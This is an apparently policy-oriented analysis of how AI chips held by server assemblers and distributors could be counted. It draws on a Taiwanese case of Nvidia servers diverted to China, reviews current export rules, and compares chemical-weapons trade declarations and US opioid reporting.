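On paper, Nvidia and Supermicro controlled these sales tightly. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document who would use the servers and for what, and promise not to resell them. Large orders also required staff from both companies to inspect the site. (Accounts disagree on whether that rule starts at eight servers or nine. An order for 130 triggers it either way, but a buyer could have stayed under it with nineteen orders of seven or fewer.)

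The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trading company. In February 2025 it took control of a company in Japan to use as a transit point that would make the servers harder to trace, according to 王 (2026), in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, a Chinese-language wire report. It got onto the approved list by means that prosecutors have not disclosed, and by July it had identified a prospective customer. Flying Tiger's president is a defendant. The man who prosecutors say really ran the company is wanted but not yet indicted.

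Albatron Technology, a listed Taiwanese company and one of Supermicro's distributors, placed the order with Supermicro on Flying Tiger's behalf, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which relays DIGITIMES. This apparently spared Flying Tiger some of Supermicro's scrutiny. When the first customer could not pay, Albatron's chief executive, Lu, allegedly introduced a Chinese buyer. The head of Long Wins, a trading company, later passed him the details of another.

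The declared site belonged to Chief Telecom, which rents out space for servers. One of its project managers is a defendant. Prosecutors say the accused knew that the site had too little electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers, and hid this.

Chang, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, allegedly told his superiors by email that the required check was complete and asked them to approve the order. Prosecutors call him the central figure in the servers' release. They say he also concealed that Flying Tiger was short of money and that the payment came from a Chinese company.

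Two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch, Lin and Wang, are also defendants. Lin handled the order. Prosecutors allege that during the second delivery, Wang hinted to Lin that he knew the servers were going to China, and Lin agreed to give him a share of the profit to keep quiet. If they are right, someone at the assembler noticed the diversion while it was under way.

The last defendant heads Chance See International, a firm that clears goods through customs.

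According to this account, people at Nvidia, the assembler, the distributor, the buyer and the declared site were all involved. Tom's Hardware quotes DIGITIMES as saying that a system meant to track every unit "was defeated from the inside". That seems fair, although the system relied more on promises about the units than on tracking them.

### Where the counts would first have differed

Suppose each firm had filed a report after the second lot left Taiwan and before the third arrived. By then Supermicro had delivered 66 servers, or 528 GPUs. The table assumes that Albatron bought and resold the servers, and that they were no longer at Chief Telecom, if they had ever been there.

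| GPUs | Received | Passed on | On hand | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | – | 528 | 0 | Yes |
| Albatron | 528 | 528 | 0 | Yes |
| Flying Tiger, as declared | 528 | 0 | 528 | No, all had gone |
| Chief Telecom, counted honestly | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The shipper-receiver difference is zero between Supermicro and Albatron, and also between Albatron and Flying Tiger. The first gap, of 528 GPUs, is between Flying Tiger's declared stock and what was in the server room. An assembler's count can therefore be exactly right even if every chip it includes later goes missing.

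However, a useful shipping report gives a destination as well as a quantity. Supermicro's would have had the correct number of servers but the wrong address, and two of its own managers allegedly knew this. Albatron's point-of-sale report would have been no better. It could have truthfully listed 66 servers sold to Flying Tiger for use at Chief Telecom's site, but that would only have repeated the manufacturer's own false information.

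Flying Tiger would not have filed a point-of-sale report, because it had presented itself as the final user. Any reporting duty that applies to distributors has this basic problem, since a trader who intends to divert servers has good reason to say it is not a trader. The duty therefore has to cover whoever holds the chips.

The table also assumes that Chief Telecom would report accurately. If the accused project manager had written its report, he could have entered 528, and all four firms' figures would have matched. SETN, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reports that the accused invented a lease and faked the appearance of a working server room (SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*).

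### Evidence the accused did not control

The easiest check was whether the site had enough power, which did not require counting servers. An eight-GPU server of this generation draws perhaps ten to fifteen kilowatts, so 130 of them need roughly 1.3 to 2 megawatts before cooling. Chief Telecom's contract with its electricity supplier, or the rating of the cables into the room, would have shown that the plan was impossible before the first server shipped. The power company's records are also harder for a dishonest project manager to falsify than a letter about capacity.

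Another clue was that a Taiwanese company short of money ordered 130 servers for its own use, and a Chinese company paid for them. The banks involved had a record of the payment, and presumably so did whoever received it. A stock balance would never show it because it counts only goods.

Supermicro had the serial numbers of 130 servers declared for use in Taiwan, none of which should have appeared in an export declaration. If Supermicro had given customs that list, and exporters had been required to enter serial numbers, customs should have detected the first shipment to Indonesia by comparing the two. The exporters could have entered false numbers, but an officer who opened one crate could then have caught them.

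Staged delivery, with a check before each new lot, would have limited the damage. Supermicro delivered two servers, then 64, then 64 more. If it had held back the third lot until an outsider had switched on the first 66, the eight servers that went through Japan would have stayed in its warehouse. If it had delivered lots of eight and waited for a check of everything delivered so far before sending the next, Flying Tiger could have diverted about eight servers before someone noticed. That would have taken seventeen deliveries and as many visits, a modest burden for an order worth tens of millions of dollars.

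No comparison of counts exposed the scheme. SETN reports that the case grew out of a drug investigation led by Taiwan's coast guard. Taipei Times credits customs officers with spotting irregularities in the last 56 servers. Supermicro told reporters that the arrest of two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities. All three accounts can be true of different stages of the case, but SETN's is worrying because it suggests that a similar group with no link to drugs might have continued undetected.

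### What the traders stood to gain

Prosecutors put the illicit gain from the 74 servers at $21.2 million, which is about $287,000 a server or $36,000 a GPU. Focus Taiwan calls the sum "proceeds", which could mean the whole sale price, while 王 describes it as profit. Profit is more likely, because $287,000 would be a low price for a B300 server when even servers with older GPUs cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000.

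If so, the head of Flying Tiger made about as much on each diverted GPU as the price of an H100 or H200 in Megaspeed's contracts. An assembler earns at most a few thousand dollars on a GPU, and often far less, so a small trader can afford to bribe several of the assembler's employees and still make a large profit.

The penalty for the distributor has been light so far. In September 2026 the Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, fined it NT$1 million (about $31,000) for serious failings in its controls over sales and purchasing, 三立新聞網 reported. The fine is less than the alleged profit on one GPU. Prosecutors, however, asked the court to give Chang and three others the maximum sentence of five years.

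The exchange's finding matters for counting because a distributor's unit reports draw on the same sales and purchasing records. Prosecutors also allege that a friend of Lin's issued four false invoices to Albatron to disguise the flow of money, which drained about NT$39 million from the company. Those invoices concerned payments, not servers, but an inspector using Albatron's paperwork would have relied on books containing allegedly false entries.

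### Sharetronic and Earthmade

The Keelung figures trace servers outward from the assembler. For Sharetronic, a Chinese company, the count starts with sales in China, where tax invoices record that it sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers. At eight GPUs each, the 308 servers would hold 2,464 GPUs, about four times as many as prosecutors say reached China in the Keelung case.

Tax invoices are fairly good evidence of quantity. In China, companies issue them through a government system, and the buyer needs a valid one to reclaim value-added tax, so both sides have a reason to get the details right. But an invoice does not show how a server entered the country, and if two traders sell the same server in turn, it will appear on two invoices. The server's brand also does not show which firm let it be diverted. Supermicro and Dell could each have correct shipping records that place all 308 machines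 somewhere else.

Someone would have to match the serial numbers of the servers in China with the manufacturers' lists to connect the two ends. Foreign inspectors can't normally search Chinese tax records, but Chinese authorities can. Under an agreement that included China, those records could become one of the few sources on imports that exporters and traders outside China don't control.

The Earthmade Computer case suggests how much one trader can handle. In October 2026, prosecutors charged the company's owner in connection with servers worth more than $300 million. At $300,000 to $500,000 each, that is 600 to 1,000 servers, or 4,800 to 8,000 GPUs. This is eight to fourteen times the number that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case. The charge is unproven and the conversion is rough, but even the low estimate is far more than one would expect from a small reseller.

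### How much passes through distributors

One could object, with some justification, that this hardly matters because most accelerators never pass through a distributor. Large cloud companies buy racks directly from Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, or from brands that those firms build for. A liquid-cooled rack is also awkward to trade, because it weighs over a tonne and needs a prepared site.

There seems to be no published figure for the distributors' share, so this estimate is rough. In April 2026 the three largest assemblers built about 518,000 of the 598,000 GPUs in Nvidia's racks, and smaller firms built the rest. If distributors handled 1% of the first group and a third of the second, they handled about 32,000 GPUs that month, or 5% of the total. Both fractions are guesses, and an overall share anywhere from 2% to 10% seems plausible.

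| Distributors' share | GPUs a year, at the April 2026 rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 144,000 |
| 5% | 359,000 |
| 10% | 718,000 |

The estimate covers only racks. Traders probably handle a larger share of eight-GPU servers than of racks, because these servers fit into ordinary data centres, and they were the goods in the Keelung case. The estimate also depends on what counts as handling. Albatron placed an order for a buyer who had already been found, which one analyst might count as a distributor's sale and another as a direct sale with a middleman.

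Even 2% is a lot of chips. More importantly, distributors' share of sales could be much smaller than their share of diversion, because smugglers choose their route. Suppose that traders handle 5% of GPUs and lose 2% of those to diversion, while other channels lose 0.1%. Traders would then account for about 7,200 diverted GPUs a year, more than half the total, and other channels for about 6,800.

Those loss rates are invented, and the known cases do not show what the real rates are. Company-1 in the American Supermicro case allegedly bought directly from the assembler, and so did Megaspeed when it ordered from Aivres. Both posed as final users, as Flying Tiger did. False end users may be the larger problem, and distributors may be only one convenient way to supply them.

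If distributors handled only a small share of GPUs, a small team could check all of their servers. For example, 359,000 GPUs a year in eight-GPU servers would be about 45,000 servers. An inspector who could switch on and scan 50 a day would need about 900 working days to check them all, so four or five inspectors could do it in a year. If travel and locked doors made the work four times as slow, it would still take fewer than twenty inspectors.

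## What existing export rules ask of assemblers and distributors

In the Keelung case, the buyer made its promises about the 130 servers to Nvidia and Supermicro, both of which stood to gain from the sale. Governments also regulate the AI chip trade, but their rules mostly govern whether a shipment may go ahead. Hardly any rules require an assembler or distributor to report how many accelerators it holds.

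| Rule | Who reports | Unit | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foundry rule, January 2025 | Chip factories | Chips sold per quarter, except those of approved designers such as Nvidia | BIS |
| US diversion guidance, May 2025 | Nobody; sellers question their customers | None set | The seller's own files |
| US rule on H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Exporters that apply for a licence | Chips shipped to US customers; processing performance sent to China | BIS |
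| US licence rule, November 2026 | Exporters and resellers | Quantity on each licence application | BIS |
| Taiwan's export permits | Exporters | Quantity per permit | Taiwan's trade agency |
| Malaysia's AI chip permit, July 2025 | Exporters and firms moving chips through the country | Shipment | Malaysia's trade ministry |
| Mexico's duty-free import programme | Factories that use it | Goods by customs code | Mexico's tax authority |

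### A quarterly count that leaves out Nvidia

The US rule closest to a regular chip count applies to chip factories. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), better known as the foundry due diligence rule, requires companies such as TSMC to report to the bureau every quarter. Each report lists a chip designer, its products, and the number of controlled chips the factory sold to that designer.

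The Foundry Due Diligence Rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies. Chips that TSMC made had reached the Chinese company Huawei, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with a reasonably modern process is a controlled AI chip. The presumption doesn't apply to chips from approved designers. For other chips, the factory or an approved packaging firm can usually overcome it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

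BIS requires reports of chip quantities only for "authorized" designers, firms from Taiwan and friendly countries that it has not yet fully vetted. It does not require them for the 33 designers on its original approved list, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet. The reports therefore omit almost every accelerator that Foxconn or Quanta puts into a rack. When BIS approves another designer, the reports stop covering that designer's chips too. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch impostors, but a stock balance depends most on data from the biggest suppliers.

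The unit is also unclear, because the factory must report a number of "integrated circuits" and the reporting paragraph does not specify whether a package with two dies counts as one or two.

Server assemblers appear to have no equivalent reporting requirement. BIS's original list of 24 approved packaging firms includes Fabrinet, which also does final assembly for Nvidia, but not Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron or Supermicro. Assemblers can instead use an exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets private companies receive controlled chips for development, production or storage without a licence, as long as they are neither located nor headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Because the exception covers storage in warehouses, it applies to much of the pipeline stock that an agreement would need someone to count.

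US law requires exporters to keep their records for five years, and BIS can demand to see them. A company that ships servers from the United States also files an electronic export declaration listing the quantity, value and recipient. Those declarations would help an inspector follow Supermicro's shipments from California, but not a rack that Foxconn sends from Taiwan to Malaysia.

### Questions for sellers to ask

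The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) recommends that sellers ask whether a customer will use the chips, keep them in stock or resell them. If the customer plans to resell, the seller should get the next buyer's name and address. If distributors also gave quantities, their answers would supply much of the information needed to work out their stock balances. But the guidance is voluntary, and sellers keep the answers in their own files.

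BIS also lists eleven warning signs. One is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the servers it is buying, which describes the rented server room in the Keelung case quite well. BIS considers it good practice to visit the site or have an independent auditor check it. It recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more, enough to power about 80 NVL72 racks, not counting cooling. The Keelung servers needed 2 megawatts at most, so a seller relying only on the size threshold would not have applied that extra scrutiny.

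The guidance has some legal force in practice because sellers may not go ahead with a sale when they know a violation is about to occur, or avoid finding out. The law firm Morrison Foerster's review of recent prosecutions, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, reports that many of the alleged schemes showed warning signs from BIS's list. A distributor that ignored those signs would struggle to plead ignorance, but it would not have to report how many GPUs it had in its warehouse.

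### The H200 test as a counting point

The H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026) comes closer to a count. It lets BIS consider licences to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, whereas BIS previously presumed it would refuse them. An applicant must state how many of the chips have gone to commercial customers in the United States for use there. China may receive no more than half of the American total, measured in processing performance. Because both totals are for the same product, this is equivalent to a limit on the number of chips. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, China can receive up to 200,000.

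The American total is hard to establish because Nvidia sells many accelerators to server makers, which know better than Nvidia which machines went to American data centres. Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of partner sales to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. If Nvidia overstated its American total by that much, the cap would let 25,000 too many H200s go to China. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant figures but does not specify how.

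The laboratory test does not verify how many chips are in a shipment, though it looks more promising as a counting point. An American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must review each shipment before it leaves the United States, but it can test a representative sample from each batch and certifies only the chips' technical specifications. If an exporter declares 8,000 H200s and the crates hold 8,100, the laboratory can truthfully certify the shipment without noticing the extra 100.

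A small change to the test would also produce a count of the chips. While the crates are open, laboratory staff could scan every module's serial number, switch on the sample to check that the labels match the chips, and send the full list to BIS. US customs would have its own figure, because the United States charges a 25% tariff when these chips enter the country on their way to China. The tariff is about $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, so customs has a financial reason to look for undeclared ones. If Chinese customs then scanned the arrivals, two governments with opposed interests would have lists of the same goods.

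Laboratory testing would cover only licensed sales to China. Smugglers have no reason to send their chips to a laboratory, and testing happens before the chips reach their users. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, told Congress that the rule would add a lot of work for the Commerce Department and depend on Chinese buyers telling the truth about their customers, according to *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld.

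### Licences for five more countries

Until 19 November 2026, an exporter could send AI servers to much of Southeast Asia without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. The requirement also covers transfers within a country, so a Malaysian reseller may need a licence to sell servers from its stock to another company in Malaysia.

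Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter or reseller reports the transaction. This exemption probably covers many chips, since American cloud companies run large data centres in the region. It might also produce better figures than the licences do, because the reports can give the number of GPUs shipped rather than the number permitted. The reports would be most useful if they included serial numbers and site addresses, and if the United States shared them with the government of the country where the chips are.

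The exception for manufacturing and storage remains in place, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A factory in Thailand can therefore presumably keep receiving accelerators without a licence, but a local buyer of its finished servers would need one unless exempt.

The same rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of computing power. The threshold is a combined 12 million points of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 points each. An operator has to know how much computing power its Chinese customers use, but it can do this without counting its spare chips.

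BIS warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules. According to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026), Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with US authorities. BIS's warning gives governments a reason to look for missing chips, but it may also make them reluctant to publish what they find.

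### Permits in Taiwan, Malaysia and Mexico

Taiwan, where many of the servers come from, requires a permit to export goods on its list of strategic high-tech products, and exporters have to declare the end user. But a sale inside Taiwan is not an export, so it doesn't need an export permit. In the Keelung case, Supermicro's servers were supposedly for a server room in Taiwan, so the government had no permit application to examine when they were sold, and officials could only have used the permit system to catch them at the border.

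Since July 2025, Malaysia has required firms to obtain a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days before they export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. These permits record chips leaving Malaysia, and the new American licences record many of the chips entering it. The two governments could in principle subtract exports from imports to estimate how many chips have stayed in the country. They would also need a count of the chips already there when the rules began, including any in Megaspeed's warehouses, and records of deliveries that needed no licence.

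Mexico requires permits for some exports with military uses, but a tax rule is more relevant to counting chips. Many factories there import parts duty-free under a programme that requires them to export the finished goods within a set period. They must also keep a computerised inventory of the parts they import, use, scrap and export, which the tax authority can audit. Foxconn's server plants in Mexico probably use this programme or something similar.

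Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a stock balance from an assembler. However, it exists to collect tax, counts goods by customs code, and has factories write off the oldest parts first, regardless of which parts actually left. A plant could therefore balance its tax inventory perfectly without knowing which GPUs are in the building. Even so, the rule suggests that a government can require electronics factories to keep running inventories without driving them away.

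### Why a full file of licences does not give the stock

A licence sets the maximum number of chips a company may move, while a stock account records how many chips are in a place after deliveries, returns, losses and theft. The two are easy to confuse because both contain quantities.

Suppose that a country has 5,000 GPUs on the day it becomes subject to licensing, and that over the next year BIS grants three licences, for 4,000, 3,600 and 2,400 GPUs. Even complete licence records would show only 10,000 GPUs, because they would omit the 5,000 already in the country.

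| | GPUs |
|---|---|
| In the country before licensing began | 5,000 |
| Delivered under the three licences | + 8,200 |
| Delivered to exempt American buyers | + 2,000 |
| Sent abroad for repair | − 300 |
| Scrapped | − 100 |
| Smuggled out | − 1,200 |
| Stock at the end of the year | 13,600 |

One buyer delayed its order, so exporters delivered 1,800 fewer GPUs than the licences allowed. The file would contain the same three licences whether smugglers had taken none or 8,000. Delivery reports would supply the second and third lines, and permits like Malaysia's would supply the fourth. Someone has to count the chips to fill in the first and last lines.

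The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have capped most countries at around 50,000 H100-equivalents each. CSIS doubted that BIS could keep a running total for every country, because BIS seemed to rely on buyers to report how much of their quota they had used. A buyer that had reached its limit could order through another company, and exporters usually cannot see where a customer sends the chips next. Exporters would also have had a reason to apply before their deals were final, to secure a share of the quota, which would have made BIS's total even less accurate. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. An international limit on computing power would face the same difficulty in counting chips.

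Some exported chips never appear in licence records. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston case involving at least $160 million worth of chips, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The paperwork described the goods as adapters and controllers, so a count of declared GPU exports would have missed them.

### A duty to report diverted chips

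The Chip Security Act is a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Its original text would require anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export advanced chips to tell BIS promptly if they obtain credible information that a chip is not at its declared location, has a different user, or has been tampered with. The bill would also require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location, which might replace some reports from companies.

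Such a duty works only if a company learns of a problem and reports it. In the Keelung case, two Supermicro managers allegedly knew and kept quiet, so the information would never have reached the person responsible for reporting. A firm that avoids checking its customers would also have little to report. A duty tied to licences would have missed sales like those to Company-1 in 2024 and 2025 if they needed no licence. The November 2026 rule has closed part of that gap.

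A less prominent clause, which matters more for counting, would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and current user of each exported chip and to demand the necessary information from licence holders. This record would be a stock account of chips abroad. But the clause does not require the department to keep it, and an assembler that receives chips under an exception might not have to contribute information.

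### BIS's capacity to check

Someone has to compare all these records with the hardware. In 2024, BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. According to Morrison Foerster, Congress has since raised the bureau's budget by 23% for 2026, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement. The bureau may therefore have more officers now, but a budget increase of that size probably would not greatly expand their coverage.

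One officer scanning 50 eight-GPU servers a day would need 340 working days, well over a year, to scan everything that a single customer, Megaspeed, is recorded as importing. Scanning racks or a random sample would be faster, but the officer would still need a complete delivery list.

In August 2025, prosecutors charged two people with exporting AI chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia, nearly three years after the alleged exports began in October 2022. The case shows that checks on buyers can work, because ALX Solutions, a Californian company, failed one in Singapore. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in the case.

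The December 2025 visit to Supermicro's customer shows the kind of deception an inspector may face. EconoTimes reports that, according to the indictment, the accused used a hair dryer the day before to swap the servers' serial-number stickers. During the inspection, the broker Willy Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. An officer with only the shipping documents and one afternoon would struggle to detect a deception prepared that thoroughly.

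### Duties that firms say they cannot meet

The American chip industry's main complaint about the foundry rule is that it sometimes requires firms to vouch for products they have not seen. In some cases, a chip factory cannot ship a wafer to a packaging firm until that firm provides an attestation about the finished chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) argues that the packager cannot do this accurately because it has not yet received the product and can attest only to the planned design.

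The objection is fair, but the packager could attest to the plan, then confirm the result after packaging. BIS's justification for the rule assumes that factories and packagers can verify transistor counts by talking to each other. An assembler is in a better position, because a stock balance covers only chips it has already received and does not require it to predict where a server will be in a year.

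The association also points out that a firm that only tests chips cannot confirm how many transistors they contain, so the packager should make the attestation. Distributors could similarly argue that they cannot verify the GPUs in sealed boxes, which is another reason to require the assembler's list.

The association also proposed exempting small quantities, up to 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each production run. Factories often make prototypes for several customers on one wafer, a few hundred dies at a time, and exempting these is unlikely to weaken a limit on computing power much. A similar exemption for finished accelerators would be riskier, because a smuggler could split an order into lots just below the threshold.

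The association wanted BIS to approve an American company's wholly owned subsidiaries automatically when it approves the company, since the parent is responsible for them. That would save paperwork, but an agreement between governments would still need a separate report from each site.

BIS estimated that the foundry rule would add about 1,700 submissions and 385 hours of work, or under 14 minutes per submission. That seems low for anyone who has to collect the figures first. If 200 assembly and distribution sites each spent a full day every month on a stock report, the work would take 2,400 days a year, or about ten full-time employees, in an industry that shipped roughly $25 billion worth of Nvidia racks in April 2026 alone. Physical counts would take more work, though factories already do some for their own accounts.

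The objection that American rules push customers towards foreign suppliers is harder to answer. The association says this is already happening, and wants the United States to coordinate its controls with other supplier countries. A reporting duty that applied only to American assemblers would give buyers with something to hide a reason to buy from foreign ones. If Taiwan, Malaysia, Mexico and China imposed the same duty, those buyers would have fewer alternatives.

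## How chemical and opioid controls count goods held by traders

If Taiwan, Malaysia, Mexico and China required their assemblers and distributors to report AI chips, several governments would hold figures for the same goods, and someone would have to compare them. Two older systems already do something similar for goods that pass through traders. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 member states, governments declare their trade in chemicals that have ordinary industrial uses but can also be used to make weapons. In the United States, manufacturers and distributors report sales of opioids and other controlled drugs to a government database called ARCOS.

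The chemical and opioid controls are not encouraging precedents. The sender's and recipient's figures do not match for about 70% of chemical transfers, and American officials had detailed records of opioid shipments for years while the opioid crisis grew.

### Seven mismatches in ten

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, divides the listed chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons and the chemicals most closely related to them, which countries trade only in tiny amounts and with advance notice. Schedule 2 contains less dangerous chemicals and weapon ingredients with some commercial use, such as in flame retardants. Schedule 3 chemicals are made in bulk for industry. In 2023, countries traded about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

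Each year companies report their trade in Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals to a national authority, which adds up the reports by chemical and partner country and declares the totals to the OPCW. The OPCW compares what one country declared as exports with what the other declared as imports. Nuclear inspectors make a similar comparison between shippers and receivers, but for individual plants rather than a whole country's trade for the year.

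The table combines figures from *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, with figures from OPCW annual reports (2024, 2025). It covers only transfers large enough that countries had to declare them.

| Year of trade | Transfers compared | Mismatched | Share | Countries involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
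| 2022 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

In *MATCH 2.0*, Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues (2025) put the rate at 66% in 2017, 74% in 2020 and 2021, and 75% in 2023. The OPCW sent them the 2023 figure before it published the annual report with the numbers above.

These reports give the number of mismatches but not the total tonnes missing or in surplus. We can work out a minimum because the OPCW ignores differences below a threshold, which is 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical. If half of the 567 mismatches in 2023 involved Schedule 3 chemicals, those declarations differed by at least 8,500 tonnes in total, or 1.5% of that year's Schedule 3 trade, and possibly by much more.

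The 70% rate sounds worse than it is, because each "transfer" is a year's total and one bad entry can cause a mismatch. Suppose a total contains 20 shipments, each with a 5% chance of an error big enough to matter. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Most totals could therefore mismatch even if 95% of shipment records were right.

### How two small traders cause a mismatch

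The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) works through a case in which all the exporters are traders. They trade benzilic acid, a Schedule 2 chemical that countries must declare once their annual trade exceeds one tonne. Countries A and B have both passed laws that apply this threshold to each company instead of to the national total. The totals below are from the OPCW, but the split between traders 2 and 3 is invented.

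| Exporter in country A | Shipped to country B | Reported to A's authority |
|---|---|---|
| Trader 1 | 1.2 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |
| Trader 2 | 0.8 tonnes | Nothing |
| Trader 3 | 0.6 tonnes | Nothing |
| Total | 2.6 tonnes | 1.2 tonnes |

Country B declares imports of 2.6 tonnes and country A declares exports of 1.2 tonnes. The gap of 1.4 tonnes exceeds the threshold, so the OPCW writes to both governments. Every company has obeyed its national law, and no chemical is missing. To explain the whole gap, country A's authority would have to find two traders that were never required to contact it. Even if it found them, the OPCW would not require country A to amend its declaration.

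The OPCW's inspectors would not normally visit any of these three exporters. Companies that buy and sell benzilic acid without producing, processing or consuming it are not declarable facilities. The convention therefore records each country's imports and exports, including what traders send across borders, but not the closing stock in traders' warehouses.

Another example in the guidance shows how much can go unexplained under the threshold. Country A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 solvent and country B declares imports of 20, a gap of 35 tonnes. A then discovers that 20 tonnes of the shipment were a different chemical. The remaining 15 tonnes are still unexplained, but the OPCW no longer treats the transfer as mismatched because the gap is below the 30-tonne threshold.

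### Why honest countries disagree

Drafting errors are among the most frequent causes of mismatches between declared exports and imports. Someone enters litres instead of kilograms, or writes "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others. Another common error is declaring the full weight of a mixture when only part of it is a listed chemical. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January creates two mismatches, one in each year.

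National laws cause many of the remaining discrepancies. Canada makes companies report every Schedule 3 transfer and Germany every transfer above one tonne, according to the Stimson Center's *Reconciling Discrepancies in the International Trade of Dual-use Chemicals* (2023). Both countries collect more than the Chemical Weapons Convention requires, which improves their own figures but can make them differ from those of trading partners that collect less.

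Traders make counting harder because the contract and the goods may take different routes. If a trader in country C buys from A and sells to B, the chemical may go straight from A to B. Several national authorities told Vestergaard and colleagues that some companies report such deals by the location of the contracting parties or the flow of money. Country A then declares an export to C that C never received. Customs unions cause a similar problem, since a small company may not treat a delivery from France to Germany as an international transfer, although the convention does.

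The OPCW complained in its *Summary of Verification Activities in 2012* (2013) that some countries had submitted no trade figures although others had named them as importers. This has probably continued. The declarations for 2023 named 124 countries as involved in Schedule 3 trade, but only 102 countries filed annual declarations for that year, so at least 22 of those named did not. Some of them may have traded too little to be required to file.

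### Twenty years of repairs

For eleven years after the convention took effect, member states had no common understanding of "import" and "export". The OPCW's voluntary *Guidelines Regarding Declaration of Import and Export Data* (2008) based both terms on the physical movement of the chemical, and recommended that countries declare the place of dispatch and the final destination but not countries of transit.

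In 2017, the most-traded listed chemicals got their own international customs codes so customs officers could tell them apart from other products. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) describes 33 chemicals as having unique codes, although two of them share a code. The OPCW has since added a standard form for explaining mismatches, new declaration software and workshops for national officials.

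The mismatch rate was 66% in 2017 and has been about 70% or higher since 2018. These repairs may have prevented a rise, but they have not solved the problem. A voluntary definition helps only when both countries use it, and each country still depends on what its traders understand and choose to report.

The procedure is also slow. For a chemical shipped in January 2023, governments would have declared the trade early in 2024 and the OPCW would have told them of a mismatch that summer, giving a smuggler well over a year's head start. Resolving the mismatch can then take from several months to over a year, because some authorities have to write to each other through embassies and sometimes get no reply.

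Vestergaard and colleagues built a prototype that compares the buyer's and seller's records of each sale before anyone adds up national totals. Its testers included twelve national authorities, and the tests used fictional countries. The prototype converted units and flagged disagreements early, which is promising, though real companies would be less cooperative than those in the test. Some officials worried that it would reveal confidential sales to governments that had no right to see them.

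One critic told the team that the whole system was "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". The objection is strong, because a smuggler who stays out of both countries' records creates no mismatch. The researchers concede that their tool is not meant to catch deliberate smuggling, but reply that officials can't tell which mismatches are suspicious until honest traders' figures agree. This seems right. If five of the 567 mismatches in 2023 had concealed a diversion, an investigator choosing cases at random would have had to check more than a hundred to expect to find one.

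### What ARCOS records

The Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS) avoids most of these problems. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) runs it under one national set of definitions.

Manufacturers and distributors must report their acquisitions and sales every quarter, or monthly with permission. The rules cover the most tightly controlled drugs, including the opioid painkillers oxycodone and hydrocodone. Each entry gives a product code, the number of packages, the date and the other party's DEA registration number. Companies also report losses and thefts, as well as their stock as of 31 December each year. The DEA therefore has the figures it needs to check each distributor's year-end stock against its opening stock, acquisitions, sales and losses.

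Opioid reporting converts packages into pills and into the weight of the active drug. A bottle of 100 ten-milligram hydrocodone tablets is one package, 100 pills or about 0.6 grams of hydrocodone, because the labeled ten milligrams include the weight of the salt. The product code fixes the conversion, so companies can't disagree about it. This is similar to counting GPU packages first and then converting the count to computing power.

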